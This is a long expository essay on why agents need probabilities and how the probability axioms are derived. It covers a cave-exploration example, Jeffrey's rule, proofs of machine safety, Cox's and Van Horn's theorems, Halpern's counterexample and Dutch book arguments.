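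- Upper or Right: 0.69 × 600 − 0.31 × 1,000 ≈ +103
- Middle: 0.14 × 600 − 0.86 × 1,000 ≈ −779
- leaving: 0

She should enter Upper or Right. If her chance of getting the gold after surviving is only 40%, the first figure falls to about −34, and she should leave, even though the pits are just as likely as before.

Henderson, Nishida and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Knowledge-Based Decision Making*, tested three ways of estimating the dangers in the full game, including the wumpus. They generated ten sets of 1,000 boards on which a path without pits led to the gold, and their program always headed for the nearest square with the lowest estimated danger. It succeeded on an average of 605 boards per thousand with a hand-written estimate, 617 with an approximate method for solving probabilistic logic, and 625 with estimates from random sampling of possible boards, so better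 probabilities helped a little. The experiment had no player that used deduction alone, so it doesn't measure how much probability adds to logic.

### Why certainty blocks learning

Credences between 0 and 1 also let an agent change its mind. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior P(A) by P(B | A) / P(B), so a prior of 0 gives a posterior of 0, whatever the evidence. If P(A) is 1, then P(B | A) equals P(B), and the posterior is also 1. An explorer who is certain that Middle has no pit will conclude from the two breezes that Upper and Right both have one. If she is also certain that Upper has none, then she gave the breeze above the start a probability of 0. When she feels it, she can't use Bayes' rule to update because she would have to divide by zero.

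Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a prior probability of one in a million, and then makes six independent observations, each ten times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The agent's credence rises to about a half. If it had started at 0, it would have stayed there however many such observations the agent made.

In the 2008 essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes doing without probabilities of 0 and 1. He rewrites probabilities as odds, P / (1 − P), so that 0.5 becomes 1 and 0.9 becomes 9. An agent then learns from evidence by multiplying its odds by the ratio of how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true to how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. On a logarithmic scale, measured in decibels, the multiplication becomes addition. For example, a probability of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels, and evidence with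 a ratio of 100 adds 20, which gives −20 decibels, or a probability of about 0.01. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99999 are 10 decibels apart, while 0.502 and 0.503 are almost in the same place. Probabilities of 0 and 1 lie at minus and plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can take an agent to either. Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, just as infinity is not a real number.

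However, probability theory uses both 0 and 1 constantly. The axioms give a logical truth a probability of 1, so "the coin lands heads and does not land heads" has a probability of 0. Continuous quantities also require zeros. If the noon temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 18 and 26 degrees, the probability that it will be exactly 20.18 is 0, and so is the probability of every other exact value, although one of them will occur. Yudkowsky admits that he would have to rederive the theorems that assume the probabilities of all the possibilities sum to 1. He points out that a real die might land on its edge, so "some number from 1 to 6" is not quite certain. That is a good reason to add "something else" to the list of outcomes, but the probabilities on the longer list still sum to 1.

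A more modest rule, which statisticians call Cromwell's rule, keeps the mathematics of probability and gives much of the benefit. It reserves 0 for contradictions and 1 for logical truths, and gives every ordinary factual statement something in between. Bayesians disagree about whether rationality requires even this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. As advice for building an agent that has to learn, the rule seems sound wherever the possibilities are few enough to list. Yudkowsky goes further and refuses to be certain even of logical truths, but that concerns logical uncertainty and needs a different kind of theory.

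### Observations that are themselves uncertain

Conditionalization itself breaks Cromwell's rule. An agent that conditionalizes on "there is a breeze here" gives that statement a credence of 1 from then on, so it can never discover that the breeze was only a draught from its own movement. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought this misdescribes most perception. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he borrows an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you have no idea which. When you hear the voice, your credence that it is Gielgud rises from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Something definite in the sound justifies the change, but you can't put it into words, so you have no sentence to conditionalize on.

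Jeffrey's rule starts from the new credences that the experience produces. If E₁, …, Eₙ are possibilities of which exactly one is true, the new credence in any statement H is

P_new(H) = P(H | E₁) × P_new(E₁) + … + P(H | Eₙ) × P_new(Eₙ).

Let H be the statement that the reader on the recording, whoever he is, loved the actress Vivien Leigh. Olivier married her, so suppose your credence in H is 0.8 if the reader is Olivier and 0.1 if he is Gielgud. Before the recording starts, you think each man is equally likely to be the reader, so your credence in H is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. After hearing the voice, your credence is 0.1 that he is Olivier and 0.9 that he is Gielgud, so your credence in H becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. If the voice had made you certain that he was Gielgud, the rule would have given 0.1, the same answer as ordinary conditionalization.

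The rule is correct only if the experience leaves the conditional credences, here 0.8 and 0.1, unchanged, a condition Jeffrey calls rigidity. If the reader broke off to say something tender about Leigh, rigidity would fail, because the recording would then be evidence about his feelings as well as his identity. Trpin (2019) argues in *Jeffrey Conditionalization* that the rule is not always safe even when rigidity holds, and describes sequences of uncertain but non-misleading observations that foreseeably cause trouble.

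In the cave, uncertain evidence can change the decision. Suppose the explorer clearly felt the breeze above the start, but the one to the right was so faint that she is only 90% sure of it. If it was real, the probabilities are the ones already worked out. If it wasn't, neither Middle nor Right has a pit, and Upper must have one. Jeffrey's rule gives:

- Upper: 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.38
- Middle: 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.78
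- Right: 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.28

Upper and Right are no longer equally dangerous, and she should now prefer Right.

Jeffrey's rule takes the 90% as her final credence in the breeze, after she has weighed everything she knows. The 90% could instead describe the sensation alone, if such a faint touch of air is nine times as probable with a breeze as without one. She would then have to combine it with her earlier credence of 0.64 that she would find a breeze there, and would end up 94% sure. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, proposed a rule for this second kind of evidence, and Jacobs discusses the two rules together in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*. A robot can often avoid Jeffrey's rule because its sensor produces a definite reading. It can conditionalize on that reading if its designers know how often the sensor gives it with and without a breeze.

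### Proofs about models

In *Certainty vs. Intelligence*, Edward Lee (2024) uses the point about certainty to challenge efforts to prove machines safe. He starts with an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when another collision threw a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise taxi. The taxi detected her and braked hard, but then moved out of the traffic, dragging her about 20 feet and stopping with a rear wheel on top of her. Lee asks what would happen if engineers had proved that no pedestrian could fit under the car. The car would assign a prior of 0 to a pedestrian being there, and no thump or scream could raise it. He concludes that certainty and intelligence may be incompatible in a machine, because intelligence requires learning.

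Lee's second argument is that a proof is always about a model. He distinguishes two uses of models. An engineer designing a chip uses the design as a standard, so a chip that behaves differently is faulty. A scientist modeling the weather has to change the model if the weather behaves differently. Software is mostly like the chip, but city traffic is like the weather. Any model of traffic will be incomplete, so a proof that a car is safe in the model doesn't guarantee that it will be safe on the street.

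This second argument is right, and it weakens the first. A proof about a model justifies certainty only that, if the car and the street fit the model, the car will not run anyone over. It does not justify a prior of 0 for anything on the road. Suppose the engineers are 99% sure that the model fits. By the uncertainty-sum theorem, they should be at least 99% sure that the car will not run anyone over. Now suppose the car skids in a way that is 20 times as probable if the model is wrong as if it fits. Their credence in the model should fall to about 83%, and the guaranteed minimum falls with it, even though the proof is still valid.

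If a proof about a model is correct, any accident of the kind it covers must involve a false assumption, which engineers can look for. SRI's *assurance cases*, a page on how engineers argue that a system is safe, treats a proof as one piece of evidence among several. Other parts of the case must show that the model matches the implementation and that the assumptions hold, and confidence in whatever remains uncertain can be expressed as a subjective probability.

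The computer scientist André Platzer has built tools that do some of this checking while the machine runs. *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a vehicle that can either accelerate or brake. Trying to prove the vehicle safe yields a condition for accelerating safely, which relates its distance from an obstacle to its speed and brakes. A learning program can then choose freely, but a verified monitor blocks any acceleration that fails this condition. Another check compares the vehicle's motion with the model and detects when the motion falls outside what the proof covers. If the engineers have several candidate models, the vehicle can obey the limits of all of them while it experiments to find the right one. It keeps the safety guarantee as it learns, so long as one of the models is adequate.

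Platzer concedes that the guarantees assume a limit on sensor errors, and he calls justifying that limit the true challenge. He also says the demonstrations so far have been small. Lee is more pessimistic about scale and wrote in 2024 that formal methods could handle only very small neural networks. But in a talk that year he suggested limiting the actions an AI can take, much as flight software limits a pilot's, and treating the AI as one more noisy sensor, neither of which requires giving up on proof.

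Lee's most radical proposal is that logic is a product of intelligence, not its foundation. Even a worm with 302 neurons feeds its motor signals back to its sensory neurons, which lets it distinguish the effects of its own movements from outside events. Lee reads this as a primitive form of prediction. Language models learned arithmetic and algebra by being trained to predict text, and in 2023 tests GPT-4 made mistakes like a student's rather than a calculator's. Perhaps, then, humans evolved logic and mathematics because these improved prediction.

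This may well be true as history, but it doesn't settle what makes reasoning correct. People presumably learned to count for practical reasons, but those reasons don't determine whether seven is prime. Bayes' rule is also mathematics, so any effect the proposal has on the standing of logic applies to probability too.

### How far the argument reaches

The cave has no noise and nothing in it moves, yet deduction still leaves the explorer stuck. Partial sensing is therefore enough to make deduction insufficient when the agent has to act without a proof and the odds affect which action is best. Noise would make her position worse. Change is not needed for deduction to fall short, nor is it enough by itself, because an agent that knew exactly how its world changes could deduce the future, as an astronomer nearly can with eclipses. Change matters mainly because it makes old observations unreliable.

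The premise about likelihood is the easiest to resist. An agent could deduce the worst possible result of each action and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Under this rule, the explorer in the cave would always leave, since any of the three squares might kill her, and the seat-belt driver would never leave home. But the rule is sensible where disaster would be far worse than any other loss and a safe action is always available. MIRI's *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) reports that engineers have used Platzer's earlier tool to verify that trains under the European Train Control System do not collide. In the same piece, Platzer is not convinced that autonomous robots will need decision theory, though he allows that they may.

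The insufficiency claim therefore holds for agents that must take risks they cannot rule out, as nearly everyone does when crossing a road. The exclusive claim needs much more support. The explorer used deduction throughout, first to establish that two squares were safe and then to discard three of the eight arrangements. She could also have avoided Middle without numbers, by preferring the explanation with the fewest pits. That rule would have failed her at the next step, because she could not have used it to work out that Upper carries a 31% risk, which is too high when the chance of gold is only 40%. Probabilities work better here, but the cave is tiny and the prior is given in the game. Robots that track their own position with probabilities show that the method can work outside a game, but not that every part of a robot needs it. A train controller that brakes whenever it cannot prove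 the track ahead is clear doesn't need a probability to make that decision, although someone still has to judge how likely its brakes are to perform as the proof assumes.

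## Deriving probability from rules for plausible reasoning

The explorer in the cave needed degrees of belief, but that doesn't show that those degrees had to obey the axioms of probability. Jaynes tries to derive the axioms from milder rules, and he begins with a policeman on an empty street at night. The policeman hears a burglar alarm, sees a jeweller's shop with a broken window, and watches a man in a mask crawl out through it with a bag of jewellery. He decides at once that the man is a thief. His conclusion isn't a deduction, because the man could be the owner, who was walking home from a masquerade party without his key, saw a passing truck throw a stone through the window, and went in to protect his stock. Hardly anyone would believe that story, and Jaynes asks why the policeman's conclusion is so convincing.

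If A implies B, deduction allows two moves: from A to B, and from the falsity of B to the falsity of A. Jaynes adds three weaker patterns, which he calls weak syllogisms:

- If A is true, then B is true. B is true. Therefore A becomes more plausible.
- If A is true, then B is true. A is false. Therefore B becomes less plausible.
- If A is true, then B becomes more plausible. B is true. Therefore A becomes more plausible.

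The woman who saw clouds at 9:45 used the first pattern, because rain requires clouds. If she learned that it would not rain, the second pattern would make clouds less plausible, since one reason to expect them would be gone. The policeman used the third. Thieves don't always wear masks or leave by the window, but they do so more often than honest people. His conclusion also depends on experience. If policemen saw such scenes several times a night and the man always turned out to be innocent, they would soon learn to ignore them.

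The idea that probability theory captures this kind of reasoning is much older than Jaynes. Laplace wrote in 1819 that it was only common sense reduced to calculation. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes treated probability as a relation between a statement and the information given. The mathematician George Pólya collected examples of plausible reasoning in books published in 1945 and 1954, and showed that even mathematicians use it to decide which theorems to try to prove. His rules gave the direction in which a plausibility should change, but not the amount. The physicist Richard Cox had filled this gap in 1946 by proving that anyone who measures plausibility with numbers and meets a few modest conditions must follow the rules of probability. Jaynes combined Pólya's patterns with Cox's proof and called the result extended logic. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) calls modern probability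 the best tool for quantified inductive reasoning, but adds that nobody has formalized such reasoning in a way that everyone accepts.

### Three requirements for a robot

To avoid arguments about human psychology, Jaynes imagines a robot whose brain he is free to design. He asks three things of it.

1. It represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers, with larger numbers for more plausible statements.
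2. Its reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense. For example, if new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged, then "A and B" must not become less plausible, and "not A" must become less plausible. Tiny changes in one plausibility must not cause jumps in another.
3. It is consistent. If it can reach a conclusion in two ways, both must give the same result. It uses all the relevant evidence it has, and it assigns the same plausibilities whenever its state of knowledge is the same.

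Jaynes thinks a machine is practically forced to meet the first requirement, because it has to store a plausibility as some physical quantity, such as a voltage. This argument is not strong, because a machine can just as easily store two voltages, and some rival theories do use two numbers for each statement. His better reason is simplicity. He wants to find out whether a single number can represent a plausibility without leading to contradictions.

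### The product rule

The notation (A | X) means the plausibility of A given the information X. At this stage it is a number on the robot's own scale, not yet a probability. The robot needs a rule for the plausibility of "A and B".

The separate plausibilities of A and B are not enough. In Jaynes's example, the next person you meet may quite plausibly have a blue left eye, and may quite plausibly have a brown right eye, but hardly anyone has both. Blue eyes and black hair are also plausible separately, and a fair number of people do have both. A rule that used only the separate plausibilities could not distinguish the two cases. So the robot first considers how plausible B is, and then how plausible A would be if B were true:

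(A and B | X) = F[(A | B, X), (B | X)],

where F is an unknown function. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, checked the alternatives. The four plausibilities that might matter are those of A, of B, of A given B and of B given A. After allowing for symmetry, they can be combined in nine ways, and he shows that five of these lead to absurd results. He prefers Jaynes's choice among the other four because it is the simplest, and admits that he has no compelling reason to exclude the rest.

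To find F, consider three statements: your train will be late (C), you will miss your connection (B), and you will miss dinner (A). Let z be the plausibility of C, y the plausibility of B given C, and x the plausibility of A given both. The robot can find the plausibility of all three together in two ways. It can combine B with C first, which gives F(y, z), and then add A, which gives F(x, F(y, z)). Or it can combine A with B first, which gives F(x, y), and then add C. Consistency requires the same answer:

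F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

This is a functional equation, whose unknown is a function rather than a number. Mathematicians have studied it since 1826 and call it the associativity equation. Multiplication and addition both satisfy it; for example, 2 × (3 × 4) = (2 × 3) × 4. Cox's argument relies on the fact that every continuous solution that strictly increases in both inputs is multiplication on a different scale.

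Counting links in a chain shows why. The first link is a plausibility a slightly below certainty, and each further link combines the result with a again. Each new link lowers the result because F is strictly increasing. The associativity equation guarantees that the result depends only on the number of links, not on the order in which the robot joins them. A chain of two links joined to a chain of three must therefore equal a chain of five, so F adds numbers of links. If we give each chain a number w that halves with every link (1/2 for one link, 1/4 for two, 1/8 for three), joining chains means multiplying these numbers. Two links and three links give 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, the number for five. With shorter links, and a w that shrinks less per link, the chains come as close as one likes to every plausibility, and the continuity of F extends the multiplication rule to all plausibilities. The mathematician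 János Aczél needed eleven pages for the full proof, and Cox found a shorter one by assuming that F is smooth enough to differentiate.

The result is the product rule:

w(A and B | X) = w(A | B, X) × w(B | X).

Here w converts the robot's scale into one on which plausibilities combine by multiplication. Suppose the robot's scale runs from minus infinity for the impossible to 0 for the certain, and F is addition, so that −1 and −2 combine to give −3. Then w(x) = 10^x converts these three numbers to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the third is the product of the first two.

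The product rule also fixes the ends of the scale. If B is certain, "A and B" is as plausible as A, so multiplying by the value for certainty changes nothing, and that value must be 1. If A is impossible, "A and B" is impossible however plausible B is. The value for impossibility must therefore stay the same when the robot multiplies it by other values, so it must be 0 or infinity. Jaynes chooses 0, since choosing infinity would only replace every value with its reciprocal.

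### The sum rule

The robot also needs a rule for "not". The plausibility of "not A" should depend on that of A, so let w(not A | X) = S(w(A | X)) for some function S. As A becomes more plausible, "not A" becomes less so, so S falls from S(0) = 1 to S(1) = 0. Denying a statement twice gives the statement back, so S(S(x)) = x. Many functions satisfy these conditions, including 1 − x and (1 − x)/(1 + x).

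The product rule narrows the choice. Take two statements, A and B, at least one of which must be true, and let their values on the w scale be x and y. The robot can calculate the value of "A and B" by starting with A. If B is false then A is true, so "A and not B" says the same as "not B" and has the value S(y). By the product rule, the value of "not B" given A is S(y)/x. The value of B given A is then S(S(y)/x), and the value of "A and B" is x × S(S(y)/x). If the robot starts with B instead, it gets y × S(S(x)/y). Consistency requires

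x × S(S(y)/x) = y × S(S(x)/y).

Let x = 0.8 and y = 0.5. With S(x) = 1 − x, both sides equal 0.3. With S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x), the left side is about 0.329 and the right side about 0.318, so a robot using this rule could get different answers to the same question.

Cox and Jaynes show that the only functions that pass for all values satisfy x^m + S(x)^m = 1 for some positive number m. The value of m makes no real difference. If m is 2, for example, the squares of the values for A and "not A" add up to 1, and the robot can simply use the squares as its numbers. Squaring doesn't disturb the product rule. In general, defining P as w^m gives

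P(A and B | X) = P(A | B, X) × P(B | X),

P(A | X) + P(not A | X) = 1.

The additivity axiom follows from the product rule and the rule for negation. Let A and B be incompatible, and let D be the statement "A or B". Then A is equivalent to "D and A", and B is equivalent to "D and not A". By the product rule, P(A) = P(D) × P(A | D) and P(B) = P(D) × P(not A | D). The two conditional probabilities add up to 1 by the rule for negation, so P(A) + P(B) = P(D). Every statement of propositional logic can be built using "and" and "not", so the two rules cover them all.

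The rules still don't give the robot its starting probabilities. To set them, Jaynes requires that equal states of knowledge get equal plausibilities. If the robot knows only that a die has six faces, swapping the labels of any two faces leaves its knowledge unchanged, so all six must have the same probability, 1/6. Real information is seldom so symmetrical, and Jaynes calls the task of turning it into probabilities open-ended.

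### Deduction and the weak syllogisms

Deduction is a special case of probabilistic reasoning. If A implies B, then "A and B" is equivalent to A, so the product rule gives P(B | A) = 1, which corresponds to inferring B from A. "A and not B" is impossible, so P(A | not B) = 0, which corresponds to inferring not A from not B.

The first weak syllogism comes from Bayes' rule. Since P(B | A) = 1,

P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B).

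Dividing by a number below 1 makes the result larger, so B raises the probability of A unless B was already certain or A impossible. On the morning walk, clouds had a probability of 0.4 and raised the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.5. In a town where 90% of mornings are cloudy, clouds would raise it only to 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. The original numbers also illustrate the second weak syllogism, since the probability of clouds falls from 0.4 to 0.25 if it is not going to rain.

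The same formula explains the policeman's confidence. Suppose one in a thousand of the people he meets at night is a burglar. Suppose also that a burglar has a 1% chance of being seen crawling out of a jeweller's window in a mask, and an honest person has one chance in ten million. The probability that someone he meets is a burglar and is seen doing this is then 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, and the probability that the person is honest and is seen doing this is about 0.0000001. The man is therefore a burglar with a probability of about 99%. If honest people did this one time in a thousand, the probability would be only about 1%. The evidence is strong because innocent people almost never behave that way. Using Pólya's rule, the policeman could conclude only that the man's guilt had become more plausible.

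### A counterexample with twelve possibilities

*A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 2011; first published in 1999) describes a set of beliefs that meets conditions at least as strong as those in the usual versions of Cox's theorem, but that no rescaling can turn into probabilities. Most writers had treated Cox's proof as sound for decades. In Halpern's example, S(x) is 1 − x, degrees of belief in incompatible statements add, and F is smooth and strictly increasing for all values above 0.

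The example has twelve possibilities, in four groups of three. Each possibility has a weight. The degree of belief in a statement is normally the weight of the possibilities in which it is true, divided by the total weight, counting only possibilities that have not been ruled out. The table omits the factors by which Halpern multiplies all the weights in a group, because they cancel when possibilities within that group are compared.

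| Weights in the group | First, given first or second | First or second, given the group | First, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In every row, F has to combine the values in the second and third columns to give the value in the last. The final entry would normally be 3/19, but Halpern moves a small weight, δ, from the first possibility to the second whenever all the possibilities in the group are open.

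With that small change, the result of combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 depends on which pair is combined first. Combining the first two gives 3/11 (first row), and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19 (third row). Combining the last two gives 5/19 (second row), and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19 (fourth row). F is therefore not associative, so it cannot be multiplication on a different scale.

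The requirement of consistency does not forbid this, because it applies only when the robot can reach the same conclusion in two ways, and with these numbers the robot never can. To do so, the robot would need a single chain of statements, each implying the next, with conditional plausibilities of 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, and the twelve possibilities contain no such chain. Cox's argument shows that the associativity equation holds for combinations of values that occur, but the proof needs it to hold for all values.

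Halpern's result matters little in practice, because his degrees of belief never differ from a true probability distribution by more than δ, which can be as small as one likes. He conjectures that every system that meets Cox's conditions is close to probability in some sense, though he doesn't define "close" exactly. He also says that his result is no reason to abandon probability, which has other justifications.

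### Repairing the proof

In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern credits Jeff Paris with the only correct and rigorous proof he knows of. Paris's proof, published in 1994, explicitly adds the assumption that closes the gap. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, there must be a chain of statements, each implying the next, whose conditional plausibilities come arbitrarily close to those numbers. Under this density assumption, the associativity equation holds for combinations of values arbitrarily close to any given one, and the continuity of F extends it to the rest.

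No finite set of possibilities can satisfy this assumption, which Halpern finds unnatural because many problems in artificial intelligence are finite. He also corrects his earlier paper by acknowledging that Cox had noticed he needed associativity for all values, and had assumed it. Halpern thinks this makes matters worse. If F is smooth and associative everywhere, it must be multiplication on a different scale, so assuming this also assumes much of what Cox wanted to prove.

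Van Horn defends density as a requirement of universality. We shouldn't need a new F for each problem, just as we don't need a new logic for each one. Suppose Halpern's robot also has to reason about a raffle with 19 equally plausible tickets. Eleven are blue, five of the blue tickets have a star, and three of the starred ones are torn. If the winning ticket is blue, the plausibility that it has a star is 5/11. The raffle therefore contains exactly the chain that the twelve possibilities lacked. The robot can now calculate the plausibility of a torn winning ticket in two ways, and the same F as before gives two different answers. To remove the conflict, Halpern would have to set δ to 0.

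Halpern had already considered this repair and thought it perhaps the most reasonable one, but he still objected that it rules out beliefs with only finitely many degrees of plausibility. Van Horn replies that even a question with only two possible answers can need infinitely many degrees. For example, if a point lies somewhere on the perimeter of a right-angled triangle, the plausibility that it is on the vertical side should rise smoothly as the triangle gets taller.

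Van Horn's position is stronger if the aim is a general standard of reasoning, but it is less decisive for an actual machine. A robot that stores each plausibility in 32 bits has only about four billion possible values, so it cannot satisfy the density assumption exactly. One can still judge its arithmetic as an approximation to a theory with infinitely many values, as one does when a computer calculates a length, but the theorem doesn't prove that the robot should approximate that theory.

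### Conditions that a critic can reject

The chain argument depends on the requirement that F be strictly increasing. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade gave an example in 1990 in which F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y. This rule satisfies the associativity equation, since the smallest of three numbers is the same however they are grouped. But in a chain of equal links, each new link leaves the result unchanged, so the chain argument fails. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) sets out Cox-style axioms that require only that F never decrease. Taking the smaller value then leads to possibility theory, a rival to probability, while multiplication leads to probability if the additivity axiom is added.

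Suppose the plausibility of missing dinner if you miss your connection is 0.3, and news of a delay raises the plausibility of missing the connection from 0.5 to 0.9. Under the rule of the smaller value, the plausibility of missing both stays at 0.3. Most people would probably say it has gone up, and Van Horn appeals to the same intuition, but he acknowledges that some people reject it. Those who do are not contradicting themselves. Jaynes therefore goes too far when he says that any method that conflicts with probability must generate demonstrable inconsistencies outside some restricted area. Such a method might violate only his second requirement, agreement with common sense.

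Weaker conditions can lead to negative numbers. Surace (2026), in *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles*, starts with values that measure some property of a statement but need not be degrees of belief. His principles still produce an additivity rule. The resulting values include quasi-probabilities, which add up to 1 but may be negative or complex, so two incompatible statements could have the values 1.5 and −0.5. To get ordinary probabilities, he has to require that the values remain well behaved when one considers only part of the full set of statements. *A Theory of Inaccessible Information* (2023) also derives quasi-probabilities, without adopting the common-sense assumptions of Cox and Jaynes. Physicists use quasi-probabilities in quantum theory, but these numbers make little sense as degrees of belief, because nothing can be less plausible than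 the impossible. This work therefore does little to challenge Jaynes's account of his robot, but it shows that the additivity rule alone does not guarantee probabilities.

Cox's theorem also assumes classical logic. Van Horn reports an objection by the philosopher Mark Colyvan that the theorem presumes the law of excluded middle, according to which "A or not A" is always true. Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians prefer, does not accept this law in general, because it treats a statement as true only if there is a way to prove it. The sum rule, by which the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1, depends on the law because it requires one of the two to be true. Jaynes says that he is extending two-valued logic and would consider a conflict with it fatal to any new logic. The assumption is harmless for statements about rain or pits, but the theorem cannot be used to argue that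 classical logic was the right one to extend. The version proved here extends only the propositional part of classical logic.

### A proof that starts with fewer assumptions

Van Horn later found a different route that avoids most of these disputes. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, doesn't assume that plausibilities are numbers, or even that any two of them can be compared. He has no functions F and S, and no explicit density assumption. He asks only that four features of propositional logic survive when one replaces "follows from the premise" by "is this plausible given the premise":

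1. Replacing a statement or premise by a logically equivalent one makes no difference.
2. Introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation makes no difference to statements that don't use it.
3. Adding a consistent premise about an unrelated subject makes no difference.
4. If the premise guarantees that A implies B, but not that B implies A, then B is strictly more plausible than A.

These four requirements determine the plausibilities completely. The probability of A is the fraction of cases in which A is true, where a case is any way of making the basic statements true or false that fits the premise.

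Rain and clouds can be true or false in four combinations, and the premise "if it rains, there are clouds" excludes only rain without clouds. Rain is true in one of the remaining three cases, so its probability is 1/3. Adding the premise that there are clouds leaves two cases and raises the probability of rain to 1/2, as the first weak syllogism requires.

The proof uses new symbols to rewrite every question in one standard form: given that exactly one of n possibilities is true, how plausible is it that the true one is among the first m? Adding unrelated premises multiplies m and n by the same number, so the plausibility can depend only on the fraction m/n. The fourth requirement then ensures that a larger fraction means a strictly greater plausibility. All plausibilities can therefore be compared, although Van Horn never assumed this.

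This result is more impressive than Cox's, but it requires the premise to contain everything the agent knows. Van Horn illustrates this with an old puzzle about three boxes, each with two drawers. One box has gold coins in both drawers, one has silver coins in both, and one has a gold coin in one drawer and a silver coin in the other. You open the first drawer of the second box and find gold. If you list only the possible contents of that box, the other drawer seems to have a 1/2 chance of containing gold. If you list the contents of all three boxes, six arrangements fit what you have seen, and the other drawer contains gold in four of them, which gives the correct answer of 2/3.

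The woman with the umbrella would have to do something similar with her experience of the weather. Van Horn's rule gives her a probability of 1/3 for rain, but her prior is 0.2. To get 0.2, her premise would have to include further facts that change the count, such as five exclusive possibilities of which exactly one brings rain. Van Horn leaves open whether people can express all their background knowledge in this way.

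Learning from experience raises the same problem. If an agent's premise is only that ten ravens were black, the eleventh is black in exactly half of the remaining cases, so the agent learns nothing about it from the first ten. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected this way of assigning probabilities and used one that assumes individuals tend to resemble each other. Van Horn answers that any such resemblance is background information and belongs in the premise. That position is coherent, but it means the theorem doesn't supply the assumptions that make learning possible.

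It also does not satisfy someone who wants only finitely many degrees of belief. If a hundred statements form a chain in which each implies the next but not the reverse, the fourth requirement gives them a hundred different plausibilities. Since Van Horn allows an unlimited number of statements, the scale must be infinite.

### What the theorems prove

For Cox's theorem to apply, a system must measure plausibility by single real numbers, respect classical propositional logic, and determine the plausibility of "not A" from that of A. It must also calculate the plausibility of "A and B" with a continuous, strictly increasing function F, and its plausibilities must satisfy the density assumption. Under these conditions, some strictly increasing rescaling turns the system's plausibilities into probabilities. Van Horn's 2017 theorem is also conditional, but it has different conditions and a stronger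 conclusion.

Short statements of the theorem often omit its problematic conditions. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) lists three assumptions: real numbers, agreement with classical logic in cases of certainty, and equal results from equivalent lines of reasoning. It concludes that probability is the only consistent extension of logic. Halpern's example with twelve possibilities satisfies all three assumptions, so they are not enough to establish that conclusion.

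The extension claim is therefore well supported for propositional logic if one accepts the conditions, most of which are reasonable for an agent that wants one method for every problem. Van Horn concedes that he cannot make a compelling case for all the requirements in Cox's version, and he thinks the most important disagreement is over whether a single number can describe an agent's uncertainty about a statement.

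Neither theorem determines how an agent should act on its plausibilities. A robot could meet all of Cox's conditions while using the cubes of probabilities as its numbers. It would obey the product rule and rank every statement in the usual order, and taking cube roots would recover the probabilities. Suppose this robot faces the woman's decision about the umbrella after the clouds have come. Its number for rain is 0.125 instead of 0.5, so it calculates the expected annoyance of going without the umbrella as 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. This is less than the one unit from carrying it, so the robot leaves behind the umbrella that she should take. The two scales are equivalent under Cox's theorem, so a reason to prefer one of them when making decisions has to come from what the agent stands to gain or lose.

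## Arguments from betting losses and from accuracy

The robot that left the umbrella behind would also lose money to a bookmaker. After the clouds arrive, it assigns 0.125 to both rain and no rain. If it treats these numbers as fair prices, it will sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains for 12.5 pence, and a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry for another 12.5 pence. It collects 25 pence and must pay out £1 whatever the weather, so it loses 75 pence. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, briefly mentioned this kind of guaranteed loss in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based a theory of credence on it. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss a Dutch book.

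### Bets that lose whatever happens

De Finetti defined a person's credence in A as the price at which she will either buy or sell a ticket worth £1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. Some rival theories let the buying and selling prices differ. With a credence of 0.6 in A, she will buy or sell the ticket for 60 pence. If she also has a credence of 0.6 in not-A, she will pay £1.20 for a ticket on each. Exactly one ticket will return £1, so she is certain to lose 20 pence.

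The Dutch book theorem shows that if an agent's betting prices violate any of the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes such bets for each axiom. If she prices a £1 ticket on a logical truth at 90 pence, the bookmaker buys it from her and she owes him £1. If she gives a statement a negative price, she pays him to take a ticket on it, and owes him another £1 if the statement is true. If A and B are incompatible, a ticket on A and a ticket on B together pay exactly what one ticket on "A or B" pays. If her total price for the two tickets differs from her price for the single one, he sells her the more expensive side and buys the cheaper side from her.

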